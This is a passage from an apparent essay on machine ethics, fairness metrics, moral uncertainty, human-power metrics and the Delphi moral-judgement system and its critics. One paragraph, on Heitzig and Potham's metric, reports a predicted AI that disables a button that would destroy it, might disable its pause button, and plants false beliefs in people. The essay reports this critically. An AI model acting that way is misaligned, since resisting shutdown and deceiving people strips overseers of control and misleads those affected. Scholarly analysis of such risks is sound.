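The right remedy also depends on the cause. Himmelreich and Lim give several possible reasons for the lower spending on Black patients that skewed the hospital algorithm. Staff may rely on stereotypes, Black patients may live further from medical services, or they may trust those services less. A hospital could respond with training in the first case, a new clinic in the second and outreach in the third, but equalising the algorithm's scores would do none of these.

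Correcting a disparity without looking at its causes can harm the people the correction is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment by Lipton and other colleagues with data on applicants to a computer science graduate programme. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender, so it favoured applicants with other characteristics that were more common among women, such as an interest in human–computer interaction. This helped women in that subfield, which already had more women, but disadvantaged women in subfields dominated by men, where the programme most needed them.

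A decision-maker also usually cannot satisfy several plausible fairness metrics at once. Some people conclude from this that fairness is impossible, but Fazelpour and Lipton conclude only that one decision-maker controls its own decisions and cannot undo every inequality that schools, employers and courts have produced. It needs a basis for choosing which inequality to address, and the metrics do not supply one. Fazelpour and Lipton recommend treating an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve a known problem and revising it if it doesn't work. They think this will need human thought "for the foreseeable future". That is a judgement about present tools, and it leaves open whether a better model of causes and responsibilities could do more.

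### When moral theories disagree

Moral theories also recommend different actions, and a designer who builds in only one imposes it on everybody who rejects it. In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed that machines should instead be uncertain about morality. The designer gives each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and each theory gives every action a score for *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. The machine multiplies each score by the theory's credence, adds the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Baum and Slavkovik give a more general formula that also covers uncertainty about the facts by assigning a probability to every combination of circumstances and theory.

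Suppose the benefits office can suspend the woman's payments at once (A) or only after a hearing (B). The first theory gives most weight to protecting public money, and the second to preventing hardship.

| Theory | Credence | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect public money | 0.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Prevent hardship | 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 7.6 | 7.4 |

The total for A is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4, or 7.6, so the machine suspends the payments at once. Suppose a third theory is added, that nobody should be subject to unchecked power. A scores 0 under this theory, because the office can cut off the woman's income before anyone examines its reasons. B scores 10, because she can challenge the office before somebody with the power to overrule it. If the new theory has a credence of 0.1, the other two fall to 0.54 and 0.36 so that the credences still add up to 1. The total for A falls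 to 6.84 and the total for B rises to 7.66, so the machine chooses B and the woman gets a hearing.

Any credence above about 2% in the third theory would have changed the verdict. Designers might therefore change what the machine does by leaving out a theory they think is very probably wrong. But A's original lead was deliberately small in this example. If it had been two points instead of 0.2, adding the third theory at 10% would have made no difference.

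A theory can be included and still have no influence, because the method also needs scores that can be compared across theories. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, which discusses such methods, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's warning that these comparisons are not always possible.

The same discussion gives the philosopher Christian Tarsney's example of two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether they value pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. Even then, there is no obvious rate of exchange between the two. In the benefits case, if the third theory's scores ran from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 10, A would win again, with 6.84 to B's 6.76. A theory that forbids A absolutely is even harder to score, because a low score understates the prohibition, while an infinitely negative one would decide every such case, however small the theory's credence.

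Researchers can also miss a moral theory when they estimate people's moral views from data. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) represents a society's moral disagreements by sorting people into a small number of classes with distinct preferences. A few classes may describe most people well, but this method could merge a small group that cares strongly about unchecked power into a larger class.

### Can a formula represent domination?

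The third theory could change the verdict only because it produced a score, but some critics would deny that any formula can represent domination. A simple case tests their claim. Ana and Beth do the same job for the same pay and hours until they retire. Ana's employer can dismiss her only for reasons a tribunal would accept. Beth's employer can dismiss her at will but likes her and never does. On Pettit's definition, Beth's employer dominates her even though he never uses his power.

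A mathematical function always gives the same output for the same input. If the input contains only what happened to each woman, Ana and Beth must get the same score, however sophisticated the function is. In practice, Beth's life would often differ from Ana's, because she would worry about her job or avoid annoying her employer. But even if she is cheerful and outspoken by nature and never thinks about her employer's power, she is still subject to it, so no function of outcomes alone can represent domination.

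The obvious reply is to change the input so that a description of Beth's situation includes what her employer can do as well as what he does. Chess programs already evaluate positions partly by searching through moves that neither player will make. A programmer could list the actions open to each employer and record which ones somebody else can block or penalise. A rule that counts an unchecked power to dismiss as domination would then distinguish Beth's situation from Ana's.

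Applying the rule to real workplaces would be much harder. Ana has little protection if the tribunal takes three years to hear a case or she cannot afford a lawyer. Pettit's definition also covers power that someone can use "more or less at will", so a programmer would need to decide how much difficulty counts as a check. These are serious practical problems, and a careless answer could hide a good deal of domination, but human judges and inspectors face them too. The example of the two workers shows only that outcomes are the wrong input for a theory of domination, not that every input would fail.

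### Measuring what people are able to do

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) takes this approach much further. It proposes giving an AI system the goal of increasing human power, defined roughly as the effective number of goals that a person can attain. The system considers many possible goals, without trying to find out what anyone actually wants. Each goal is a set of states of the world that a person might wish to bring about, and the system estimates how likely she would be to succeed if she pursued it. The estimates allow for her habits and mistakes and for other people's behaviour.

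The system measures a person's power by squaring each of these probabilities, adding the squares and taking the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can be sure of attaining either of two goals has one bit of power, and someone with four such goals has two bits. Squaring gives more weight to goals the person can reliably attain, so two certain goals add 2 to the sum, while four goals with a 50% chance each add only 1 in total.

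Suppose that Ana and Beth each have four possible goals: to take a holiday, change shifts, speak at a political meeting or join a union. Ana is sure to attain whichever she chooses, so she has two bits of power. For Beth, the calculation averages over all the goals that her employer *might* have, so his actual kindness does not count. If half of those goals would lead him to stop her from speaking or joining, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 2.5, and she has about 1.3 bits. Beth therefore scores lower than Ana even though their lives turn out the same.

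It doesn't quite measure domination, because Beth's score still depends on how likely interference is. The model of human behaviour includes social norms. If these make employers so reluctant to interfere that Beth's chance of speaking or joining rises to 99%, she has 1.99 bits, almost as many as Ana. For Pettit, an employer who could interfere at will would still dominate her. The measure also counts every goal equally, whereas Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties. If Beth lost the ability to speak at political meetings but could now choose the colour of her uniform, her score might not change.

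Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's scores in a way that favours people with little power. Each person adds to a total for *disempowerment*, which the system tries to keep low. In the 2025 version, a person with no choice adds 1, a person with one bit (a choice between two options) adds ½, and a person with two bits adds ¼. Taking away someone's last choice between two options therefore adds ½ to the total. Giving more options to another person who already has two cannot make up for this, because that person's contribution starts at ½ and always stays above zero. Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to a minimal individual right.

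The protection weakens quickly as the number of people grows. If *two* other people each go from two options to more than four, their combined contributions fall by more than ½, and the system would count the change as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a general formula for how far designers can strengthen the protection. A parameter, ξ, sets the aversion to inequality, and one person's last choice is safe from the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each. The 2025 version sets ξ at 1, which protects against one other person, while protection against a million would require a value of about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might already seem extreme, but with ξ at 1, a small minority in a large society would have very little protection.

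A machine designed to empower people could also come to resemble the kind master in Pettit's account of unfreedom. In the 2025 model, people plan as if the machine might take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. This gives the machine a reason to make binding promises, which Pettit would presumably welcome. But the final score for human power depends on what the machine is actually expected to do, so a helpful machine can score highly while keeping a great deal of unchecked power. Heitzig and Potham predict that it would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because using that button would end its help for good. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them coordinate badly, and Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options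 as interference.

The experimental evidence is slight. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated human, who could not open a locked door. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a machine can compute the measure and act on it in a tiny world, but with only one human, the experiment could not test domination between humans. The 2026 paper is mainly mathematical, and says that its analysis did not investigate people's capability to influence other people's power, which is the relation between Beth and her employer. Both versions also assume that the machine has a good model of the world and of human behaviour.

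Heitzig and Potham expect their metrics to miss some aspects of power, so they recommend that the machine pursue a high score only moderately. The main version adds up individual scores, so it probably misses collective power. Workers who can each do very little alone may win better conditions together, and a rule against organising could harm them as a group more than any individual score would show. In a footnote, they suggest also measuring what groups can achieve together, which would bring the method closer to Young's account of oppression.

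### Historical wrongs and repair

The same test works for past injustices. Suppose two villages each have two farming families, one owning 80 hectares and the other 20. In the first village, the larger farm grew through fair purchases. In the second, the grandfather of the larger farm's owners seized the extra land. A function that depends only on present holdings must give the same result for both villages, even though the poorer family in the second has a claim that the poorer family in the first lacks.

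Once again, adding the history to the input removes the logical obstacle. Baum and Slavkovik allow historical facts among the factors a machine considers, and in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model, two otherwise identical situations count as different if the machine made different promises before reaching them. There are also explicit principles to apply. As Mills recounts, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the justice of a holding depends on how people acquired it and passed it on. His principle of rectification calls for a best estimate of what would have happened without any past injustice. If the estimate for the second village is that each family would now own 50 hectares, the richer family owes the poorer one 30.

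It is hard to estimate how much land the poorer family would own today without the seizure, since it might have sold some, bought more or moved away. If it now owns 20 hectares and reasonable estimates of what it would have owned range from 35 to 60, the debt ranges from 15 to 40 hectares, and whoever chooses the estimate largely decides the case. The range widens with every generation, and the surviving records may come mostly from the family that took the land. A formula can express this uncertainty, for instance as a range, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

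Some formal methods exclude history by design. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure is anonymous, like most fairness metrics, so it depends on how much power people have and not on who has it. It also covers only the present and the future. If the two families in the second village exchanged farms, the measure would not change, provided the land gave both families the same power. Its preference for equality would help the wronged family while that family was poorer. If the family had since become rich in some other way, the measure would give it no claim to the stolen land, whereas Nozick's principle still might. Designers can drop anonymity, which is not among Baum and Slavkovik's minimal conditions for combining moral values, but the designers would then need to specify which past wrongs count, who inherits the claims and who must compensate them.

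Even a principle that covers past wrongs may go unused. Mills observes that the seizure of Native American land and the enslavement of Africans were among the clearest violations of property rights in American history, so Nozick's principle appears to have radical consequences. Yet in the forty years after the book appeared, philosophers who wrote about Nozick hardly ever discussed reparations. Mills thinks this was because most of them were white and these wrongs had not harmed them. Similarly, the benefits office's software might contain a sound rule for compensating people whose payments it had wrongly suspended, but never apply it because nobody had recorded which suspensions were mistakes.

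## Learning morality from crowds: the Delphi system and its critics

The best-known bottom-up system is Delphi, which learned from people's verdicts on examples rather than from written principles. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, put it on a public website in October 2021. Visitors typed in an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and received a verdict, in this case "It's bad". By mid-2022 they had sent more than four million queries. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised account of the work in 2025.

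Delphi is primitive by the standards of current language models. It is still worth studying because its makers released their data and reported where it failed, so anyone can trace how the crowd's opinions shaped its moral judgments.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe building Delphi from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Further training on questions about everyday common sense produced a model called UNICORN. Moral judgements often depend on such knowledge. For example, judging whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that live sockets are dangerous. The researchers then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million moral judgements.

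Delphi labels an act as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "It's rude". For a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it outputs agreement or disagreement and a phrase, here "no, women can".

The model is trained to predict the annotators' answers. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the annotators' answers more probable. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) describe the usual method, which is to minimise the sum of −log p(j | s) over all the examples, where s is a situation and j is an annotator's judgement of it. An example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gives the annotator's answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is only 0.1.

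Suppose that 70 out of 100 annotators call an act rude and 30 call it fine. The training loss is lowest when the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so a perfectly trained model reproduces the split. But if the software shows only the most likely answer, users read "It's rude" without learning that 30 people disagreed. The minority's view disappears, as it does under the rule that a driverless car should always follow the majority.

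Delphi learned a good deal about context, although this procedure includes no explicit moral principles. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On new examples from the Norm Bank, it scored 92.8%. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with thirty, while the later GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier and longer account by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), shows that the 92.8% comes from a generous measure, based on whether crowdworkers found the answers plausible. Delphi scored 80.4% when it had to match one of the three labels exactly.

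Jiang and colleagues conclude from the comparison that general-purpose models have a limited moral sense. LaCroix's objection to the Moral Machine benchmark applies here too. The score measures agreement with the people who labelled the Norm Bank, so a model that correctly disagreed with them would score lower.

Small changes in wording could also change Delphi's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judged practising the drums "okay" at 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing so "if others don't see it" was "okay". Genocide was wrong, but adding "if it creates jobs" made it "okay". Jiang and colleagues trace such errors to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions. This weakness matters for questions of power because people who defend an injustice tend to describe it in such phrases. The developer who evicted Sandy, for example,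 could have mentioned the jobs his new building would create.

### Whose judgements the Norm Bank contains

The Norm Bank combines five existing datasets of very different sizes.

| Dataset | Items | Share | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | 86.7% | Rules of thumb about situations from online forums, an advice column and short stories |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 8.6% | Crowdworkers' stories about moral and immoral acts |
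| Scruples | 28,296 | 1.7% | Pairs of acts to compare |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | 1.7% | Social media posts, with judgements of whether they are offensive |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | 1.3% | Clear-cut everyday cases |

The total of 1.7 million overstates the number of separate opinions. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, and the researchers turned each into roughly five items by rewording it as a question, adding background or reversing the judgement. For example, they turned the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings into the statement that it is rude to do so, and taught Delphi to reject that statement. These variations help a model cope with different phrasings but add no new points of view.

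The annotators were mostly educated white people in the United States who did small paid tasks online. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe Delphi as a predictor of these participants' judgements, which they don't necessarily endorse as correct. Delphi's judgements about other places are uneven. It correctly labelled a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

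Social Bias Frames, the main protection against prejudice, made up less than 2% of the Norm Bank. Each item pairs a post with a verdict on posting it, so "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women" counts as bad. A larger share might have made Delphi better at spotting insults, but it would have taught it little about structural injustice, which can occur without anyone being insulted, as in Sandy's case. The rest of the Norm Bank is also largely about personal conduct, since people who write to an advice column usually ask about their husbands, flatmates and colleagues. ETHICS excludes divisive subjects such as capital punishment by design.

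Jiang and colleagues defend the bottom-up approach partly on political grounds. They argue that collecting many people's views of simple cases relies less on researchers' own values than writing down principles, which requires deciding which ones deserve consideration. They concede that complete neutrality may be impossible. The table suggests how much discretion they still had, because their choice of datasets meant that Delphi learned mostly from personal quarrels.

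In the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe asking Delphi how much it was acceptable to spend on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi's answers were that $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Allen and Karlan comment that poorer families may feel these answers favour the rich. Other visitors got racist and sexist verdicts from Delphi, and within days the institute added a disclaimer, followed by terms and conditions that users had to accept. A revised version removed some of the worst answers.

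### Context, verdicts and averages

Better data could remove many of these errors, but Talat and colleagues argue that the project would still be mistaken, and that a model of this kind is "unsafe at any accuracy".

Talat and colleagues first point out that short descriptions such as "stealing money if you are bored" don't say who is acting, whom they are stealing from or what led up to it. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when reading about them than when acting them out in virtual reality. They add that there may be no way to determine in advance which parts of the context matter.

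Delphi's answer that ignoring the boss's phone call during a meeting is okay shows how missing context can hide power. The advice is sensible for Ana, whose employer can dismiss her only for a reason that a tribunal would accept. Beth, whose employer can dismiss her at will, would risk her job by following it, and that risk is missing from the answer. She could add to her question that she can be dismissed at will, so the example doesn't show that text can never carry enough context. But she would have to know that this was relevant, and nothing in the answer would prompt her to add it, whereas a good human adviser would ask about it.

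Talat and colleagues also object that the data mix morality with other things. Delphi outputs "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It outputs "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first answer rests on health and the second on religious doctrine. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who see no clear line between convention and morality. The line can matter a great deal to people at the margins of a society, because they often break its conventions without harming anyone.

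Delphi's makers call it descriptive, meaning that it reports what people believe. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgement ranks one way of acting above another, so a system that produces such judgements is normative whatever its makers intend. A sociologist can report that most people in a town disapprove of divorce without advising anyone, but a machine that answers "It's wrong" to a woman who asks about leaving her husband is telling her what to do.

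Jiang and colleagues respond by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from many countries since 1981. The survey reports which opinions are most common without endorsing them, and they think people can read Delphi's outputs in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because survey results include the number of people asked, where they live and how much they disagreed, while Delphi prints "It's wrong" without mentioning anyone's opinion. If it printed "70 of 100 American annotators called this wrong", much of the objection would no longer apply. Jiang and colleagues suggest roughly this kind of output for future work. The objection therefore counts against presenting a prediction as a verdict, but does not rule out machines that learn people's moral opinions and report them as opinions.

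Conflicting opinions enrich a description of a society but cannot all belong to one consistent moral code. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions. In reflective equilibrium, a method they take from Rawls, people adjust both their principles and their judgements of cases until the two agree. This is a fair defence of using inconsistent data, but Rawls's method relies on that adjustment to resolve the inconsistencies, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve them in this way.

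The objection most relevant to oppression is about averages. Talat and colleagues recall a contest where the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the truth. They consider it a category error to treat morality in the same way, since the ox has a single weight that anyone can check. Jiang and colleagues mention a similar case, guessing the number of marbles in a jar, and suggest that combining many judgements might bring people closer to moral truth, if such a thing exists, but they don't commit to the idea.

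Averaging people's judgements removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most people share. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is common in much of Europe and held by most people in some areas. A model trained on those people's judgements could inherit the prejudice. Suppose that 60% of a population is prejudiced and the rest are fair-minded. A panel of 11 randomly chosen annotators will have a fair-minded majority about one time in four, whereas a panel of 1,001 will almost never have one. Collecting more judgements from the same population would therefore make an unfair verdict more likely.

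The example is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that moral questions, unlike the weight of an ox, have no single answer. If no answer were better than another, the majority could not be wrong about the Roma. But Talat and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that suggestion. It works equally well if right answers exist and counting opinions is an unreliable way to find them.

They also call such a system "populism without democracy", because it appeals to what most people think without letting anyone take part in a debate. Past majorities accepted slavery and condemned homosexuality, and these views changed because people kept arguing against them in public. The Norm Bank's annotators were paid to label sentences one by one. A Roma annotator could have recorded a different verdict, but it would have counted as one answer among many, and the annotator had no opportunity to change anyone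 else's mind.

### Who answers for the verdict

The last part of the critique concerns responsibility. A crowdworker who calls an act rude can defend that opinion or withdraw it. Delphi recombines many such opinions into verdicts on new cases, which the crowdworkers have never seen and don't control. According to Talat and colleagues, these verdicts appear to express the views of the public but can't be attributed to any particular person or company, so nobody seems to be responsible for them. If a manufacturer built such a model into a larger product, a person it harmed might not even learn that a moral prediction had played a part. European data protection law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but those rights are hard to use when people don't know about the prediction.

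Part of this argument reflects the state of language models in 2022. Talat and colleagues doubted that any neural network could handle ambiguities like "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", where "with a cheeseburger" could describe either the victim or the weapon. They also held that language models imitate language without understanding or communicative intent, and so lack the agency that moral debate requires. Models have since improved too much for these claims to describe current ones. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on them, because a machine that understood every word could still make it hard to find out who had chosen its values.

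Some responsibility for Delphi's answers still lay with the Allen Institute, which chose the datasets, trained the model and published it. When visitors made fun of the answers, the institute changed the model. Public ridicule was thus a crude way to contest them, and it worked because the institute cared about its reputation and let anyone type in a question. No visitor had a right to a correction, which was tolerable for a research demonstration that decided nothing about the people who used it. A benefits office that used the same model would need a formal process through which claimants could challenge the model's verdicts and somebody outside the office could overrule them.

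Talat and colleagues would rather not build the model at all. They think engineers should leave moral reasoning to people and give AI systems safeguards that, like a car's seat belts, improve safety without any sense of ethics. This resembles van Wynsberghe and Robbins's point about the heart monitor, and both give little guidance on software that already sorts claims or removes posts with nobody checking. Such software acts on somebody's moral choices whether or not it contains a model of ethics.

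### A test of equal rights

Talat and colleagues used prejudice against Roma people as an illustration but did not test Delphi for it. The best evidence on how Delphi treats disadvantaged groups comes from its makers, Jiang and colleagues. They combined 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as "women" or "poor people", to produce 8,094 prompts like "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has every right in the declaration, and counted any answer that denied someone a right as evidence of bias.

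Delphi failed 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. The failures clustered around poverty and nationality. The failure rate was 6.07% for identities defined by socioeconomic status, such as poor, homeless and lower-class people, and it was also high for people from North Korea and the Middle East. Delphi failed no prompts about gender or sexual orientation. It also occasionally denied rights to wealthy and beautiful people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention privilege except to criticise it, which could have given words associated with privilege negative connotations.

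The researchers then changed "have" to "should have", as in "poor people should have the right to own property". The failure rate fell to 0.2%, or about 15 prompts, including some on homeless people and North Koreans. Jiang and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the model has learned people's aspirations against social bias.

The two wordings differ in meaning. "Homeless people have the right to own property" can mean that they are morally or legally entitled to own it, in which case a denial is an error. It can also mean that their society honours the right, in which case a denial may accurately report an injustice. The fall in the failure rate suggests that many of the original failures were not judgements that poor people *deserve* fewer rights, but it doesn't show which meaning Delphi's answers reflected in any particular case. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a failure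 may simply be a misreading of the sentence.

The fall also does not prove that Delphi had anything like an ideal of equality. Delphi may have agreed with sentences containing "should" and "right" because they resembled statements that annotators nearly always accepted. Blanket agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the 38 statements describe violations, such as people being held in slavery, and call for disagreement. But a system can agree with a general principle and still fail to apply it in a particular case. Respondents to the Moral Machine did something similar when they favoured the rich in the pictures and then chose equal treatment of rich and poor on a slider. To check for this, the researchers would have had to compare Delphi's verdict on, say, a landlord who refuses a homeless applicant with its verdict on a landlord who refuses an applicant who has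 a home.

The scoring can also penalise accurate answers about oppression. A perfect score requires answering that homeless people have all their rights and that they should have them. A person who understands their situation might answer that they should have these rights but in practice often don't, and the test would count half of that answer as bias. Mills criticised ideal theory for assuming that institutions work as they should, and a system trained to pass both versions of the test could learn the same assumption.

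### Affirming rights and recognising domination

Even an unambiguous test of equal rights would not cover most aspects of domination. Domination is a relation between two parties, but each prompt names one group and one right, and most don't mention anyone who holds power over the group. The statement about slavery is an exception, since a slave is Pettit's clearest example of a dominated person. But a system could reject slavery with very little ability to identify less obvious cases. Delphi could affirm that Ana and Beth have the same right to equal pay without taking into account that Beth's employer can dismiss her whenever he likes.

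Testers could check whether a system detects domination by keeping the treatment the same and changing only the power. In one description, an employer lets a worker speak at a political meeting although he could dismiss her for it. In the other, he lets her speak and a tribunal would stop him from dismissing her. A system that detected domination would flag something wrong in the first description, even though the employer behaves equally well in both. The human-rights test contains no such pairs. Delphi's answers often changed with small changes of context, so it might have distinguished the two cases, but its erratic answers about drums and cats give little reason to be confident that it would.

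The form of Delphi's answers would cause further difficulty. Letting a worker speak is a good act, but a label of good or bad can't express the complaint that she needed permission. Delphi could also judge general statements, such as "employers should be able to dismiss workers at will", so the format doesn't entirely exclude questions of power, but its training data offered few examples from which to learn about them.

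Delphi did better when a sentence made the wrong explicit. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an employer picks a man over a better-qualified woman on the grounds that women often take parental leave, and Delphi labelled this "sexist". That description includes the employer's reason. No such reason lay behind the hospital algorithm that used spending as a measure of need, and a description of its design would have sounded reasonable.

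These gaps concern one collection of examples and one test, so they leave open whether a machine could learn to recognise domination. They support the performance objection rather than the representation objection.

### Two attempts at repair

Delphi's developers agreed that learning from a crowd was not enough. Rawls, whose work inspired the project, had proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgements of cases. By 1971 he held that moral theory must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can also correct popular judgements. The researchers tried two ways of adding such principles to Delphi.

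The first, Delphi+, used extra training data. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from the public website, including about 13,000 on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other social identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers kept conflicting corrections, which gave about 200,000 pairs of queries and answers. The table shows the percentage of human-rights prompts that each version failed.

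| Identities | Delphi, "have" | Delphi+, "have" | Delphi, "should have" | Delphi+, "should have" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07 | 2.02 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Country of origin | 1.81 | 1.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Nationality | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Disability | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Overall failures roughly halved on the "have" prompts, with no loss of accuracy on the Norm Bank. On the "should have" prompts, failures fell only slightly, from about 15 to 11. For religion, the failure rate on the "have" prompts rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, though a single prompt could double a rate that low. On the same prompts, Delphi+ still failed about three times as often for socioeconomic status as overall, but its highest failure rate was now for continent of origin, at 2.30%.

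Delphi+ shows that the choice of questions matters, since about 78,000 extra queries made a measurable difference, compared with 1.7 million items in the Norm Bank. But the answers still came from crowdworkers. The method works if a question exposes a prejudice that most annotators reject once they see it written down, but it will reinforce the prejudice if they share it, as the majority does in Talat and colleagues' example.

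The second repair added written rules. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system that splits the description of an event into parts, rewords it and collects Delphi's verdict on each part and version. Another model lists what the event probably involves, such as someone suffering pain. The system then produces further verdicts by applying rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, which include prohibitions on killing and deceiving. It discards some verdicts to reduce contradictions and takes a majority vote among the rest.

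The system chooses which verdicts to keep by finding the highest score. It earns 3 points for keeping Delphi's verdict on the whole description or a rewording of it, and 1 point for keeping a verdict on a part or from a rule. It also earns 1 point for every contradictory pair from which it drops at least one verdict. Suppose Delphi calls genocide "okay" if it creates jobs, but calls genocide on its own wrong, and three rules agree that it is wrong. Keeping all five verdicts earns 3 + 4 = 7 points. Dropping the first earns 4 points for the remaining verdicts and 4 for the contradictions removed, a total of 8, so the system drops it and answers that the act is wrong. With only two rules, both choices would earn 6 points.

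The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the website, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary cases from the Norm Bank. It also produces a diagram of the verdicts and contradictions, which lets someone trace a mistake to its source and correct it. That would help a person contest a decision if they could see the diagram and someone were required to consider their objection.

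In both tests, though, the correct answer was the one most annotators gave. The second half of Rawls's method is meant to let principles overrule a prejudiced majority, but a test of this kind would count every such correction as an error. The figures show that rules can make a model match the crowd's judgments more closely in strange cases, but they cannot measure whether rules make it fairer than the crowd.

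Gert's principles would also do little to help Sandy. They mainly concern what one person does to another, and nobody in her story killed, hurt or deceived her. One rule is about whether an act is lawful, which would count in favour of her eviction. Jiang and colleagues chose Gert's list to demonstrate the method, without endorsing the list. Other designers could add a rule about unchecked power, but they would then have to defend a contested political principle as their own choice, which learning from a crowd was supposed to make unnecessary.

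### Consensus or progress

The psychologist Ben Kenward and the philosopher Thomas Sinclair described this difficulty before Delphi appeared, in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (2021). They argue that designers may slow moral progress whether they encode the current moral consensus or more progressive values.

Their argument about consensus starts from commercial incentives. People trust machines that agree with them, so companies will tend to build machines that reflect their users' values. Users may then hand over moral decisions to these machines, as some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them, and gradually lose the habit of deciding for themselves. Moral progress has usually come from minorities who won over the majority through argument, example and self-sacrifice. Someone who consults a machine instead of other people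 hears less from such minorities. The machine may also ease a guilty conscience by confirming that ordinary behaviour is acceptable.

Kenward and Sinclair compare the result to outdated law. Parts of English employment law still reflect rules for masters and servants, because later rules built on earlier ones and people found reasons to defend what already existed. They also cite a suggestion that Canada's use of algorithms in immigration already reinforces views about the worth of different kinds of migrants.

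The obvious alternative is to give the machine better values than its users have. Kenward and Sinclair object that a small group of engineers would have to choose those values, which would be less democratic than trying to follow public opinion. The machine might also fail to persuade anyone. People often resent those who seem morally superior and discount advice from outsiders, and they could see a preaching machine as both. It cannot set an example or make a sacrifice, so it can use only the weakest methods of persuasion, such as offering sensible reasons.

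The evidence for all this is indirect. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that few machines made moral decisions when they wrote, and they knew of no research on whether people resent a moralising machine as they resent a moralising neighbour. They accept that progressive machines might sometimes help. Their comparison with rabbis can also be used against their argument, since people relied on conservative authorities long before computers, and a machine that replaced a prejudiced adviser could be an improvement even if it only reflected average opinion.

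Delphi's results suggest a partial solution. Kenward and Sinclair observe that the values people profess are usually more progressive than those they act on. Changing "have" to "should have" may have drawn on these professed values. A designer could use principles the public already accepts, such as equal rights, to correct verdicts that conflict with them. These principles have a better claim to legitimacy than an engineer's private convictions, and they set a higher standard than people's habits do.

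Relying on people's professed values works only where the public has accepted the relevant principle. In a region where most people openly despise the Roma, professed values may be no better than actual behaviour. The method would also have missed sexual harassment before anyone had named it, because there was no professed principle to apply. In such cases progress depends on people who reject the consensus, and a system that gives a single verdict doesn't show users that anyone disagrees. Kenward and Sinclair note that software can support human decisions without computing moral values. A machine that does compute them could at least report who disagrees and why, although its designers would still have to decide how much weight to give a minority's view when the machine must act.

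## Combining judgements: majorities, minorities and participation

A machine that must act needs one verdict, even when its designers have collected many people's judgements. Combining those judgements into one verdict is called aggregation, and the choice of aggregation rule determines how often people in a minority get their way. Some designers also ask people to help set a system's rules, which raises the question of whether taking part gives them any control over the system.

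### An election among models of voters

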